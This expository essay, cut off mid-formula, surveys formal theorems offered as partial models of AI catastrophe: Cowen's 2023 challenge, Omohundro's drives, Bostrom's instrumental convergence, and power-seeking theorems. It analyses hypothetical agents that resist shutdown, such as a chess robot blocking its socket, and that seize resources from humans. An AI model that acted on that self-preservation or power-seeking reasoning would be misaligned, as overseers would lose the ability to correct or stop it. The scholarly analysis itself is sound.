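# Formal theorems offered as partial models of AI catastrophe in the 2023 debates

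## The demand for a formal model and the results offered in reply

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity have mostly argued in prose. They imagine a system more capable than its makers, with goals that differ from theirs, and reason from there to a loss of human control. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked them for a mathematical model of that process, with assumptions anyone could inspect and results anyone could check against data. By then researchers had proved a few theorems about pieces of the argument, such as why a machine with almost any goal might benefit from staying switched on. Whether those theorems provide even part of what Cowen wanted depends on their assumptions and on whether real AI systems fit those assumptions.

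### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, who teaches at George Mason University and writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, put the demand most bluntly in May 2023 on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's interview podcast. A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI write, quotes him under the title *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Cowen had asked well-informed acquaintances for "any actual mathematical model of this process", meaning the process by which the world ends. He reported that after some twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out."

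Cowen drew a comparison with COVID and climate change, which both have many models, some of them with data. A reader can look at one, decide whether to like it, and see how it does against the evidence. He complained that the people worried about AI preferred to publish very long essays that pile argument on argument and raise the reader's anxiety. He also had policy in mind. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) reposted the show's summary of the episode, according to which the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

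Cowen was asking for explicit assumptions that others could dispute and for predictions that data could contradict. A theorem can make the assumptions explicit, but it does not yield testable predictions by itself.

A month earlier, Cowen had made the same demand of Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen's April 2023 blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans? Model this!* answered a paper by Hendrycks. Cowen conceded that plenty of his own papers are strings of verbal arguments, but he asked why not apply the many models in evolutionary biology and economics before leaping to such an extreme conclusion. He particularly wanted the model to include people's choices about which AIs to reproduce and the contracts people could apply to them.

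*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three, since developers will build many different agents, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. He then argues that selection favours selfish agents, where "selfish" means only that an agent spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, he expects an agent told not to get caught breaking the law to outcompete one told not to break it, because the first has more options.

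For mathematical backing Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, an identity for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Write z for the trait, w for the number of copies an agent leaves, W for the average of w, and d for the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies. Then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w · d) / W

Suppose that half of a population of agents would break the law if they could get away with it (z = 1) and half would not (z = 0). If firms make three exact copies of each agent in the first group and two of each in the second, the covariance is 0.25, W is 2.5, and the first group's share rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. If customers prefer law-abiding agents, so that firms make two copies of each agent in the first group and three of each in the second, the first group's share falls to 40% under the same equation.

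The equation holds whichever way the population changes. The alarming conclusion depends entirely on the sign of the covariance, which Hendrycks argues for in words. His argument has some substance. The paper's list of traits likely to spread begins with usefulness to the user, followed by merely appearing useful, and an appendix argues that people under competition select whatever keeps them competitive, so human choice gives little protection. But a modeller would have to quantify that pressure and weigh it against buyers' preference for agents that please them, so Cowen's complaint about this paper seems fair.

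### Theorems, models and forecasts

Cowen's own example, the epidemic model, helps distinguish terms that people in this debate use loosely. The simplest epidemic models divide a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered. New infections occur at a rate of b·I·S/N per day, and recoveries at g·I. The number of infected people therefore rises exactly when b·S/N is greater than g. This result is a theorem because it follows from the model's equations alone, so it would be true even if no disease had ever existed.

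The mathematics is a model, a simplified picture whose parts stand for things in the world, because it comes with the claim that COVID spreads roughly as those two rules describe. That claim can be wrong, for example because the rules ignore that frightened people stay at home. A forecast also needs numbers. With b at 0.3 and g at 0.1 per day, infections rise until only a third of the population can still catch the disease, and an epidemiologist who trusts those values can predict when infections will peak.

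A partial model covers only some links in a chain of events. The two epidemic rules don't include hospital beds, so nobody can calculate a death toll from them alone, but they are still informative about how the disease spreads. A theorem about AI can serve as a partial model only if some real system fits its assumptions at least roughly.

### The replies to Cowen

The most substantial suggestion in the forum thread was a chain of premises that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written before the challenge. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as follows. By 2070:

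1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the agents with wrong goals will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
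6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Assigning each premise 90% gives a 53% chance of catastrophe, 80% gives 26%, and 50% gives under 2%. The commenter who proposed the argument doubted that Cowen would like it, or that an argument in which every premise has to hold suits the subject.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, August 2023) presents an interactive program based on Carlsmith's premises. A user sets six sliders, and the program calculates the risk. One sample setting gives 0.37%. Estimates from the AI safety researchers who had reviewed Carlsmith's report give a median of 9.15%. These researchers disagreed so much that Martin and colleagues fitted a second probability distribution to the spread of opinion, which implies that about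 a tenth of experts put the risk above 17%. The program makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it is still closer to a forecast than to the kind of model Cowen had described, because its key numbers come from people's judgement about each step and not from an account of how the step happens. When a commenter offered the program as an answer to Cowen, another made much the same objection, saying that an economist would want to see the incentives of the AI companies, the AIs and the regulators, and what follows when they all act on them.

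*Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), a blog post of 4 April, made a similar suggestion in response to Cowen's April post. It pointed to the writer Rohit Krishnan's AI version of the Drake equation, which multiplies a string of factors to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy might be sending out signals. Krishnan's version also multiplies guesses together.

One person built a small simulation in which the alignment of AI systems (how well their goals match what people want) improves at first, then falls fast once the systems' skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. Its creator called it too simple to count as strong evidence and sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

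Others rejected the request for a model. One commenter in the thread argued that nobody knows which technical paths lead to human-level AI or what such a system would prefer, so any mathematics at this stage would be a pretence of knowledge, and worse than having none. Another, elsewhere, asked what model could have warned the ground sloths, ten million years ago, about the descendants of chimpanzees. This objection has some force, because a modeller at the time would have had to imagine weapons before any existed, and the result would have been speculation in mathematical notation. But rejecting the request on these grounds is awkward for those who also publish probabilities of doom, since the same ignorance affects those estimates.

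Still others wondered whether Cowen knew of the existing quantitative models of AI timelines and economic growth by Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and others. One reply pointed out that these models do not extend to AI killing people.

A user of the prediction site Manifold opened a market on whether the challenge would succeed. It would resolve to "yes" if Cowen publicly acknowledged by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed an actual mathematical model of existential risk from AI. The forum thread gives these terms but no outcome. Because the market depended on Cowen's personal verdict, even a known result would be weak evidence of the models' quality.

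In 2024 an AI safety researcher wrote that the field had basically ignored the challenge, and offered a model. It adds one option to a textbook exchange economy: one consumer, a superintelligent AI, can kill everybody else and take their goods. The model always has an equilibrium in which the AI does so, and no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The researcher admitted that this felt almost like cheating. The model assumes that the AI has the power to seize everything, and the result is little more than a consequence of preferring more goods to fewer.

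### The vocabulary of the theorems

The theorems use a few terms that a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate. The robot is an agent, something that acts in an environment. Its policy is the rule for what it does in each situation, such as returning to the dock when the battery is low and otherwise heading for the nearest dust. Its reward function assigns a number to each state of the environment. Suppose the manufacturer gives the robot one point for every minute its dust sensor reads zero. An optimal policy is one that earns the most reward possible, which here might well mean parking in the cleanest corner of the flat.

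The owner has preferences about how the flat ends up, and a utility function represents them by giving higher numbers to outcomes the owner prefers. Suppose the owner's utility is 10 for a clean floor with the vase intact, 6 for a dirty floor with the vase intact, and 2 for a clean floor with the vase broken. The sensor reading is a proxy, an objective that stands in for what the owner wants. It is a poor proxy even if nobody tampers with the sensor. Cleanliness and the vase are both attributes, features of the world that the owner cares about, but the proxy measures only cleanliness. It therefore ranks the clean floor with the broken vase above the dirty floor with the intact one, the reverse of the owner's order.

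In his 2008 analysis of "basic AI drives", Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom developed this idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments with a certain structure, optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep options open, which they interpret as seeking power. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, an agent eventually leaves its owner worse off if it keeps optimizing a proxy that omits some attributes the owner cares about.

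### Who cited the theorems

All three were in print before Cowen spoke, yet the comments in the thread on his challenge mention none of them. The clearest documented citation from around 2023 is in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), a position paper that ties the case for AI risk to current training methods. It introduces instrumental convergence with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead, then credits Turner and colleagues with "a formal statement" of the thesis. In its summary, a state's power is its average value across a wide range of reward functions, and optimal policies for random reward functions "statistically tend to move to high-power states". It adds that Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to some suboptimal policies, and Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended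 them to agents that learn goals of their own. The paper cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell separately, to support the claim that an AI which exploits small loopholes in its constraints may cause arbitrarily bad outcomes.

The paper first appeared in 2022, before Cowen's challenge, and was not a reply to him. Ngo and colleagues kept revising it, and the later text cites work from 2024, so some of these citations may postdate the challenge. They call their conjectures "pre-formal" and defend this approach on the grounds that neural networks are effectively black boxes, that new behaviour can appear with little warning, and that progress is fast. The paper cites the theorems as one kind of support among several, including experiments on language models.

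In June 2023 Hendrycks, whom Cowen had challenged by name, and his co-authors published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. It has sections on proxies and power-seeking but does not cite Omohundro, Turner's theorem, or Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Instead, it illustrates the problem with proxies through two examples. In colonial Hanoi, officials paid a bounty per rat tail, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. In a boat-racing game, an AI piled up points by circling three targets without finishing the race. The section on power-seeking uses Russell's coffee example and draws heavily on Carlsmith. Hendrycks may have had his own reasons for leaving out the theorems. In the appendix to his natural selection paper, he contrasts "fitness convergence" with instrumental convergence and criticizes earlier accounts of AI risk for relying on fragile mechanisms.

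The surviving record for 2023 is sparse and contains no case of anyone sending Cowen the theorems, though someone may have done so. The clearest statement that the theorems answer a demand for rigour comes from a later work by a critic, Thorstad, who writes that theorists offered power-seeking theorems precisely because the informal arguments had failed to persuade. If that is right, the theorists were responding to an older complaint than Cowen's, since Thorstad's list of such theorems begins with one from 2015 by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Cowen's "not a single model" was too strong if a formal treatment of any step counts as a model, but it is easier to defend if a model must cover every step to the catastrophe and be tested against data.

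Formal work has continued since. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) restates instrumental convergence in decision-theoretic terms. He finds some truth in the thesis but perhaps limited predictive use, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give unless its final goals are known. He concludes that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

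Thorstad argues that two of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument appeal to instrumental convergence. One is that agents with the right goals are much harder to build than agents with the wrong ones, and the other is that some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over humans. The power-seeking theorems could serve as a partial model of those two premises. Other evidence is needed to judge whether companies will want to build such agents and whether humans could stop one that sought power.

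## Basic AI drives and the claim that advanced agents maximize utility

The power-seeking theorems grew out of a prose argument by Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was developing self-improving software. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will appear unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. The paper came out in a conference volume in February 2008, so later writers usually date it to that year.

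### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute summary he gave in March 2008, predicted that such a robot would fight any attempt to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. His reasoning has four steps:

1. An agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility can lose resources and gain nothing in return, by its own standards. (Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.)
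2. A system that can redesign itself will look for such weaknesses and remove them.
3. It will therefore come to act, as nearly as it can afford to, like an expected-utility maximizer.
4. A maximizer with almost any goal will protect that goal, preserve itself and acquire resources.

The second step makes the argument specific to AI. Markets and natural selection also select against irrational behaviour, but only the kinds that competitors already exploit. Omohundro expected a system that can inspect its own code to consider every weakness that anyone might ever exploit, and to fix each one unless the repair would take too many resources.

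From these steps he derives the following drives:

- to model its own workings and improve them
- to clarify its goals, express them as a utility function and act rationally
- to protect the utility function from modification
- to protect whatever measures its utility from corruption
- to protect itself from harm
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently

The grouping varies. A companion paper, Omohundro (2007), *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, has just four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

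The drive to protect the measurement of utility is the least obvious. Suppose the chess robot keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to maximize that number, the easiest method is to overwrite it and stop playing. Omohundro thought a system whose goal concerned actual games would treat such tampering as a threat. The robot's behavior therefore depends heavily on which of the two goals its designers managed to install.

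Omohundro also allowed three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting its stored utility function to equal zero. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage. Or it might adopt a desire for revenge and reveal it to rivals so that they believe its threats. He considered the first two unlikely in practice and the third more interesting.

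Omohundro proves very little of this. Other people proved the theorem behind the first step, and philosophers dispute whether it supports what he took from it. He does derive a rule for using resources efficiently. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, considers two programs that share a fixed amount of memory and run faster with more of it. For example, if the programs take 100/x and 400/y seconds with x and y units of memory, and there are 30 units in total, an even split gives a total of about 33 seconds. The best split is 10 and 20, which gives 30 seconds, and at that point a tiny increase in memory would save the same amount of time in either program. The rule follows by calculus for any agent that already has a utility function and something to divide. Omohundro relies on plausibility for the claims that an agent will acquire a utility function, guard it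 and resist shutdown.

Whether a utility maximizer resists being shut down depends on its goal and its circumstances. Suppose the chess robot's goal is to win as many games as it can, and its owner is about to unplug it. If it carries on playing, it will win 10 more games first. If it spends that time blocking the socket, it has a 50% chance of staying on and winning 1,000. Blocking the socket is worth 500 expected wins, so a maximizer does it. Now suppose the goal is for chess robots in general to win games, and the owner wants the socket for a newer model that will win 1,200. Playing on is now worth 1,210 wins (10 plus the newer model's 1,200), while blocking the socket is worth 1,100 (an even chance of 1,000 or 1,200), so a maximizer plays on and lets itself be unplugged.

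### The expected utility theorem and the money pump

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the expected utility theorem in 1944. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or regards them as exactly equal.
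- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same goes for any other odds.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

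An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For example, an agent might assign a utility of 10 to being in Memphis, 6 to New York and 0 to Chicago. A lottery with a 70% chance of Memphis and a 30% chance of Chicago then has an expected utility of 7, so the agent prefers it to being in New York for certain.

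The theorem of 1944 establishes that two ways of describing an agent's preferences are equivalent. It doesn't mention trades, money or losses. In his Stanford talk, however, Omohundro described the basic content of the theorem and its later extensions as being that an agent that does not behave like a maximizer is "vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit". Deriving that warning from the theorem takes a further argument, which philosophers call a money pump.

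Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it starts in Chicago with $100 and is charged $1 for each move to a city it likes better. It pays to go to New York, pays again to go to Memphis, and pays a third time to return to Chicago, where it now has $97. After 100 moves it is in New York with nothing, though it preferred every move to staying put. No utility function fits these preferences, because Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis.

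This pump works against cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. It is much less clear that an agent has anything to lose by violating completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences might be unable to rank a ticket to Memphis against a ticket to New York. If it regarded them as exactly equal, adding a dollar to the Memphis ticket would make it prefer that ticket. But because its preferences are incomplete, it still can't rank the two after the dollar is added, even though it prefers the Memphis ticket with the dollar to the Memphis ticket alone.

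A trader could try to exploit this. The agent starts with the Memphis ticket and the dollar. It has no preference against swapping them for the New York ticket, so it may agree. It also has no preference against then swapping the New York ticket for the Memphis ticket alone. If it agrees again, it has given away a dollar for nothing.

### Thornley's objection

Three months before Cowen's EconTalk interview, the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first step of Omohundro's argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He observed that for about fifteen years people in AI safety had been citing "coherence theorems", which they said state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless some utility function represents it as maximizing expected utility. (A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would have served the agent better, as keeping the $100 would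 have served the traveller better.) Thornley examined the cited theorems, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and concluded that none of them states this.

*There are no coherence theorems* drew a long and irritable discussion. One critic in the comments compared its claim to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because nobody has proved that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem hold universally. (Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.) Thornley answered that he was using "coherence theorem" as earlier writers had defined it. He seems to have the better argument, because Arrow's theorem has a conclusion about voting, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's has no conclusion about dominated strategies.

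Another critic tried to supply the missing theorem. He proposed charging an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade around the cycle. Where the agent had no ranking between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle. He said that this argument, combined with a known result in statistical decision theory, gives at least one coherence theorem, and that Thornley's title is therefore false.

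This more serious reply depends on whether the agent accepts the swaps. Thornley points out that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. The agent with the tickets may still swap Memphis plus a dollar for New York. It then refuses the Memphis ticket without the dollar, because it has already turned down Memphis plus a dollar, so it loses nothing. The drawback is that the agent has to remember its past choices, and what it will accept depends on them.

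Philosophers who study money pumps don't all agree with Thornley about completeness. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* claims to find compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. The disagreement matters in practice because, if a useful agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, designers might be able to build one that has no preference about whether somebody presses its off switch.

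Thornley's objection considerably weakens the first step as Omohundro stated it. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that an agent with cyclic preferences will lose money to a trader who knows about the cycle, if the agent keeps accepting trades.

### Would an advanced system remove its inconsistencies?

Even a perfect set of money pumps would only show that an inconsistent agent loses in some possible situation, but Omohundro needs advanced systems to actually avoid such losses. The philosopher Adam Bales examines this part of the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. In his reconstruction, unless an agent maximizes expected utility, somebody can offer it a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Exploitable agents are plausibly less competent, and sophisticated systems are likely to be competent, so sophisticated systems are likely to maximize expected utility. Bales argues that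 this argument fails, though he thinks the way it fails is instructive about how to model advanced AI.

The argument is weak where it infers that an exploitable system is incompetent. Suppose a system has an inconsistency that would let a trader take $50 from it, and such a trader turns up once in ten years, so the expected loss is $5 a year. If checking every decision for consistency costs $1,000 a year in computing, a competent system will leave the flaw alone. Omohundro's proviso about cost allows for this, but he gives no reason to think that repairs will usually be cheap.

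The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work is otherwise close to Omohundro's, also finds no strong general reason for an agent to remove all of its incoherence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) considers an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability, so that a clever bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, has little to lose from some incoherence and may save effort by tolerating it.

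In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who are sympathetic to Omohundro's worries, separate a weak version of his thesis, that generic AI designs could end up with these drives, from a strong version, that they very likely would. They consider the weak version nearly certain, but think the strong one requires the advantages of becoming a maximizer to outweigh some real disadvantages. An agent that replaces its messy goals with an explicit utility function will afterwards sacrifice anything it left out for the smallest gain in what it included. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own goals may therefore reasonably decide that the conversion is too dangerous. A group of agents might also agree to forgo strict rationality to get along. The pressure to become a maximizer is greatest where competitors actively look for weaknesses, as in a financial market.

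Armstrong and colleagues also cite humans as counterevidence. People aren't expected-utility maximizers, many make no effort to become more rational, and some damage their minds for pleasure, yet most don't repeatedly lose money to the same trick. Several readers objected to the example. One argued that a person who gives up some brainpower for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as a maximizer would. That seems right about drinking, but it doesn't explain why people remain inconsistent in ways that bring them no pleasure. The time and effort needed to become consistent may explain much of that.

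### What a utility function rules out

Even if an advanced system acts as if it were maximizing a utility function, an observer could not predict anything about its behavior from that fact alone. Armstrong and colleagues note that any sequence of decisions can be explained by some utility function, perhaps a very complicated one.

Any agent maximizes expected utility for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the agent acts at each moment just as it actually would, and 0 to every other history. The agent's behaviour then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. With a utility function of this kind, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer, and so is one that helps its owner switch it off.

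The traveller who circles between three cities until the money runs out also maximizes a utility function, one defined over whole histories that assigns the highest utility to circling. By that function, the traveller has lost nothing. The money pump counts as a failure only if we assume that the agent cares about money and about which city it is in, and doesn't value the journey for itself. That is usually a sensible assumption about people, but for an AI system it is part of what Omohundro would have to establish.

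The last step of Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to goals that concern the state of the world, such as the number of chess games won, and that resources help to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues go further and suggest that general statements about maximizers hold only for agents with relatively simple goals. They consider it fairly justified to assume that agents will have such goals, because human morality would be hard to write in code, but they acknowledge that this is still an assumption.

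### Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom dropped the claim that self-improvement turns agents into utility maximizers, and started from the question of which means are useful for many ends. His instrumental convergence thesis has two parts. The first is that there are several instrumental values whose attainment would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he infers the second, that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". (Whether the inference is sound is a dispute of its own.)

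Bostrom's five instrumental values are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. The list closely resembles Omohundro's. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an agent might feel and resist. He noted that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive. Later lists are similar. Tarsney, for example, mentions survival, goal preservation, resources, information, and keeping one's options open.

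Bostrom pairs this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. For example, an extremely capable system might care only about calculating the digits of pi. Together, the two theses imply that such a system could threaten people without being hostile to them, since people are made of matter it could use and might try to stop it.

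An agent with a very limited goal might still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might be 99.9% sure that all 32 meet the specification, and another inspection might raise that to 99.99%. The gain in expected utility is tiny, but a strict maximizer will keep acquiring resources and checking the paperclips if it loses nothing by doing so and has no better use for the resources.

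Bostrom attaches several similar conditions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily obtain resources or turn them into something useful. Agents with equally powerful rivals may find that others already own everything within reach. A software agent that can copy itself need not care about any one copy, and might regard the continuity of its goals as its survival. Bostrom's claim about unlimited expansion is strongest for what he calls a singleton, a superintelligent agent with no serious opposition. His paper contains no formal model, so a reader can't calculate how wide the "wide range" of goals and situations is.

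### The first attempt at a proof

In November 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, announced a mathematical model meant to support these claims. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the model requires few assumptions about the agent's internal workings and illustrates why capable agents would nearly always extract resources from places they don't care about, provided those resources are worth more than the resources used to extract them. The model appears in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016).

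In the model, a universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. An action can change the state of its region and can use up or produce resources, and some actions are available only to an agent that has the right resources. The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

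U(final state of the universe) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent carries out the best strategy its resources allow. It makes no mistakes and knows the consequences of everything it might do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define an agent as indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of the region. A null action is one that produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every step returns at least the resources put into it and at least one step also produces new resources.

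Their central theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i. Let u be the highest total utility the agent can achieve in the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose region i contains a "cheap lunch" that the agent has enough resources to use alongside its other plans, and that the resources gained would make possible a strategy elsewhere worth more than u. Then every optimal strategy includes at least one action that takes resources from region i. A weaker theorem drops the requirement that the gained resources be useful, and establishes only that some optimal strategy takes resources.

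Suppose a universe has two regions, a factory and a village. The agent gets one point for each paperclip in the factory and nothing for anything in the village. The factory has enough iron for 100 paperclips. The agent can send a digger to the village and get it back with enough iron for 50 more. It can then make 150 paperclips instead of 100, so every optimal strategy takes iron from the village.

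A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the region a little. If its score for region i can vary by at most D, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region whenever the resources gained would allow a strategy elsewhere worth more than u + D. If the agent assigns 40 points to an untouched village and none to one it has dug up, leaving the village alone is worth 140, so the agent digs. At 60 points, leaving it alone is worth 160, and the agent stays away.

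The theorems assume the agent is indifferent to humans by giving it a utility function whose score for the human region is constant, or nearly so. Nothing in the model shows that a real AI system would have such a utility function. The authors instead argue informally that human preferences are complicated and an AI's goals are unlikely to match them. The theorem also assumes that the region's resources would allow a better outcome elsewhere and that collecting them would use up no more than it yields. If people in the region could destroy the agent's equipment, collection might use up more than it yields, and then the theorem would not apply.

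The conclusion is also weaker than it first seems, because an action counts as taking resources if it yields anything new. Buying a tonne of iron from the villagers counts, and so does bulldozing their houses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to prefer trade only while it brings in more than force would. Whether it does depends on the balance of power between the agent and the villagers, which the theorem does not specify.

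The Bit Universe is a toy example of a region losing nearly everything. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose the human region reads 1011 and has weight 0, while another region reads 0000 and has weight 1. The agent can burn all four human bits and use the energy to turn the other region into 1111, for a score of 4. If it left the human region alone, it would have to burn two of the other region's bits to flip the remaining two, for a score of 2.

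An agent that values the human region may still change it. If that region has weight 3 instead, the agent burns a bit elsewhere and uses the energy to turn 1011 into 1111, which harms the inhabitants if they preferred the original pattern. In the Bit Universe, the agent burns or sets to 1 practically every bit within reach, whatever the weights are. That result depends heavily on the scoring rule, under which more 1s are always better and leaving bits unchanged has no value in itself. An agent with some preference for keeping the human region as it was might leave 1011 alone.

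The authors write that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. They concede that literal maximization would require something close to omniscience, and that the model can't determine when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. They present the model as support for Omohundro's drives in general, but the theorems are about resources. The model can represent the agent's death only crudely, for instance as a region entering a state after which the agent's actions have no effect.

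Still, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. They reply that an indifferent maximizer that can mine the asteroids will also take what is on Earth, unless taking it uses more resources than it yields. They estimate that a square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds on the order of 10⁸ joules in living matter, about ten days' worth of sunlight. Anyone who expects such a machine to ignore the Earth therefore has to explain why collecting that energy wouldn't be worthwhile. But the model assumes that the machine is indifferent and a maximizer, so it doesn't address doubts about either assumption. It also considers one utility function at a time, so it can't show how common the dangerous ones are. Turner and colleagues'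 theorem about MDPs addresses that question.

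## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, came to this question while trying to stop robots from causing side effects. He gave simulated robots a task and deducted points whenever an action changed their ability to achieve other, randomly generated goals. In one test, a robot could shove a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path around it. The penalty favoured the longer path, although nobody had specified that the box mattered. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner recalled that he could not formally explain why the ability to achieve random goals should have anything to do with damage that people care about. He worked through small environments to find out, and realized that he was also studying instrumental convergence.

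Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, look for what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions. The version published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, contains much more general theorems than the early versions. Unlike Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Turner and colleagues don't assume that the environment contains resources or that the agent's goal depends on them. They need only states, actions and rewards.

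### Options as lists of visits

Suppose a robot on the doorstep of a house can either press its own off switch or go into the hall. From the hall it must go into the kitchen, the study or the bedroom, and the door of whichever room it enters locks behind it for good. This environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), because what happens next depends only on where the robot is and what it does, not on how it got there. The MDP is finite, with six states: doorstep, hall, off, kitchen, study and bedroom. The last four are terminal. The robot always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues leave the reward function unspecified at this stage so that they can compare what the robot would do under different reward functions.

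The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0.9, 10 points are worth 9 if they come one step later and 8.1 if two steps later. An agent with γ near 0 cares about almost nothing beyond the next step.

Because a state gives the same reward on every visit, a policy's total reward depends only on how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted:

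discounted visits to a state = sum over all steps t of γᵗ × (probability of being in that state at step t)

If the robot switches itself off at γ = 0.9, it makes 1 visit to the doorstep and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted visits to the off state. If it goes to the kitchen, it makes 1 visit to the doorstep, 0.9 to the hall and 8.1 to the kitchen. Both totals are 10, and for any policy the total is 1/(1 − γ). A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits times reward. If the off state gives half a point per step, the kitchen gives one point and the other states give nothing, then switching off is worth 4.5 and going to the kitchen is worth 8.1.

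The theorems concern these lists of visits, which Turner and colleagues informally call the agent's options. The robot has four options on the doorstep, three in the hall and one when it is off.

### POWER

Philosophers often define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The most an agent can earn from state s with reward function R is its optimal value, V*(s, γ), so one could measure power by averaging this number over many reward functions. Turner and colleagues make two corrections to that average:

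POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

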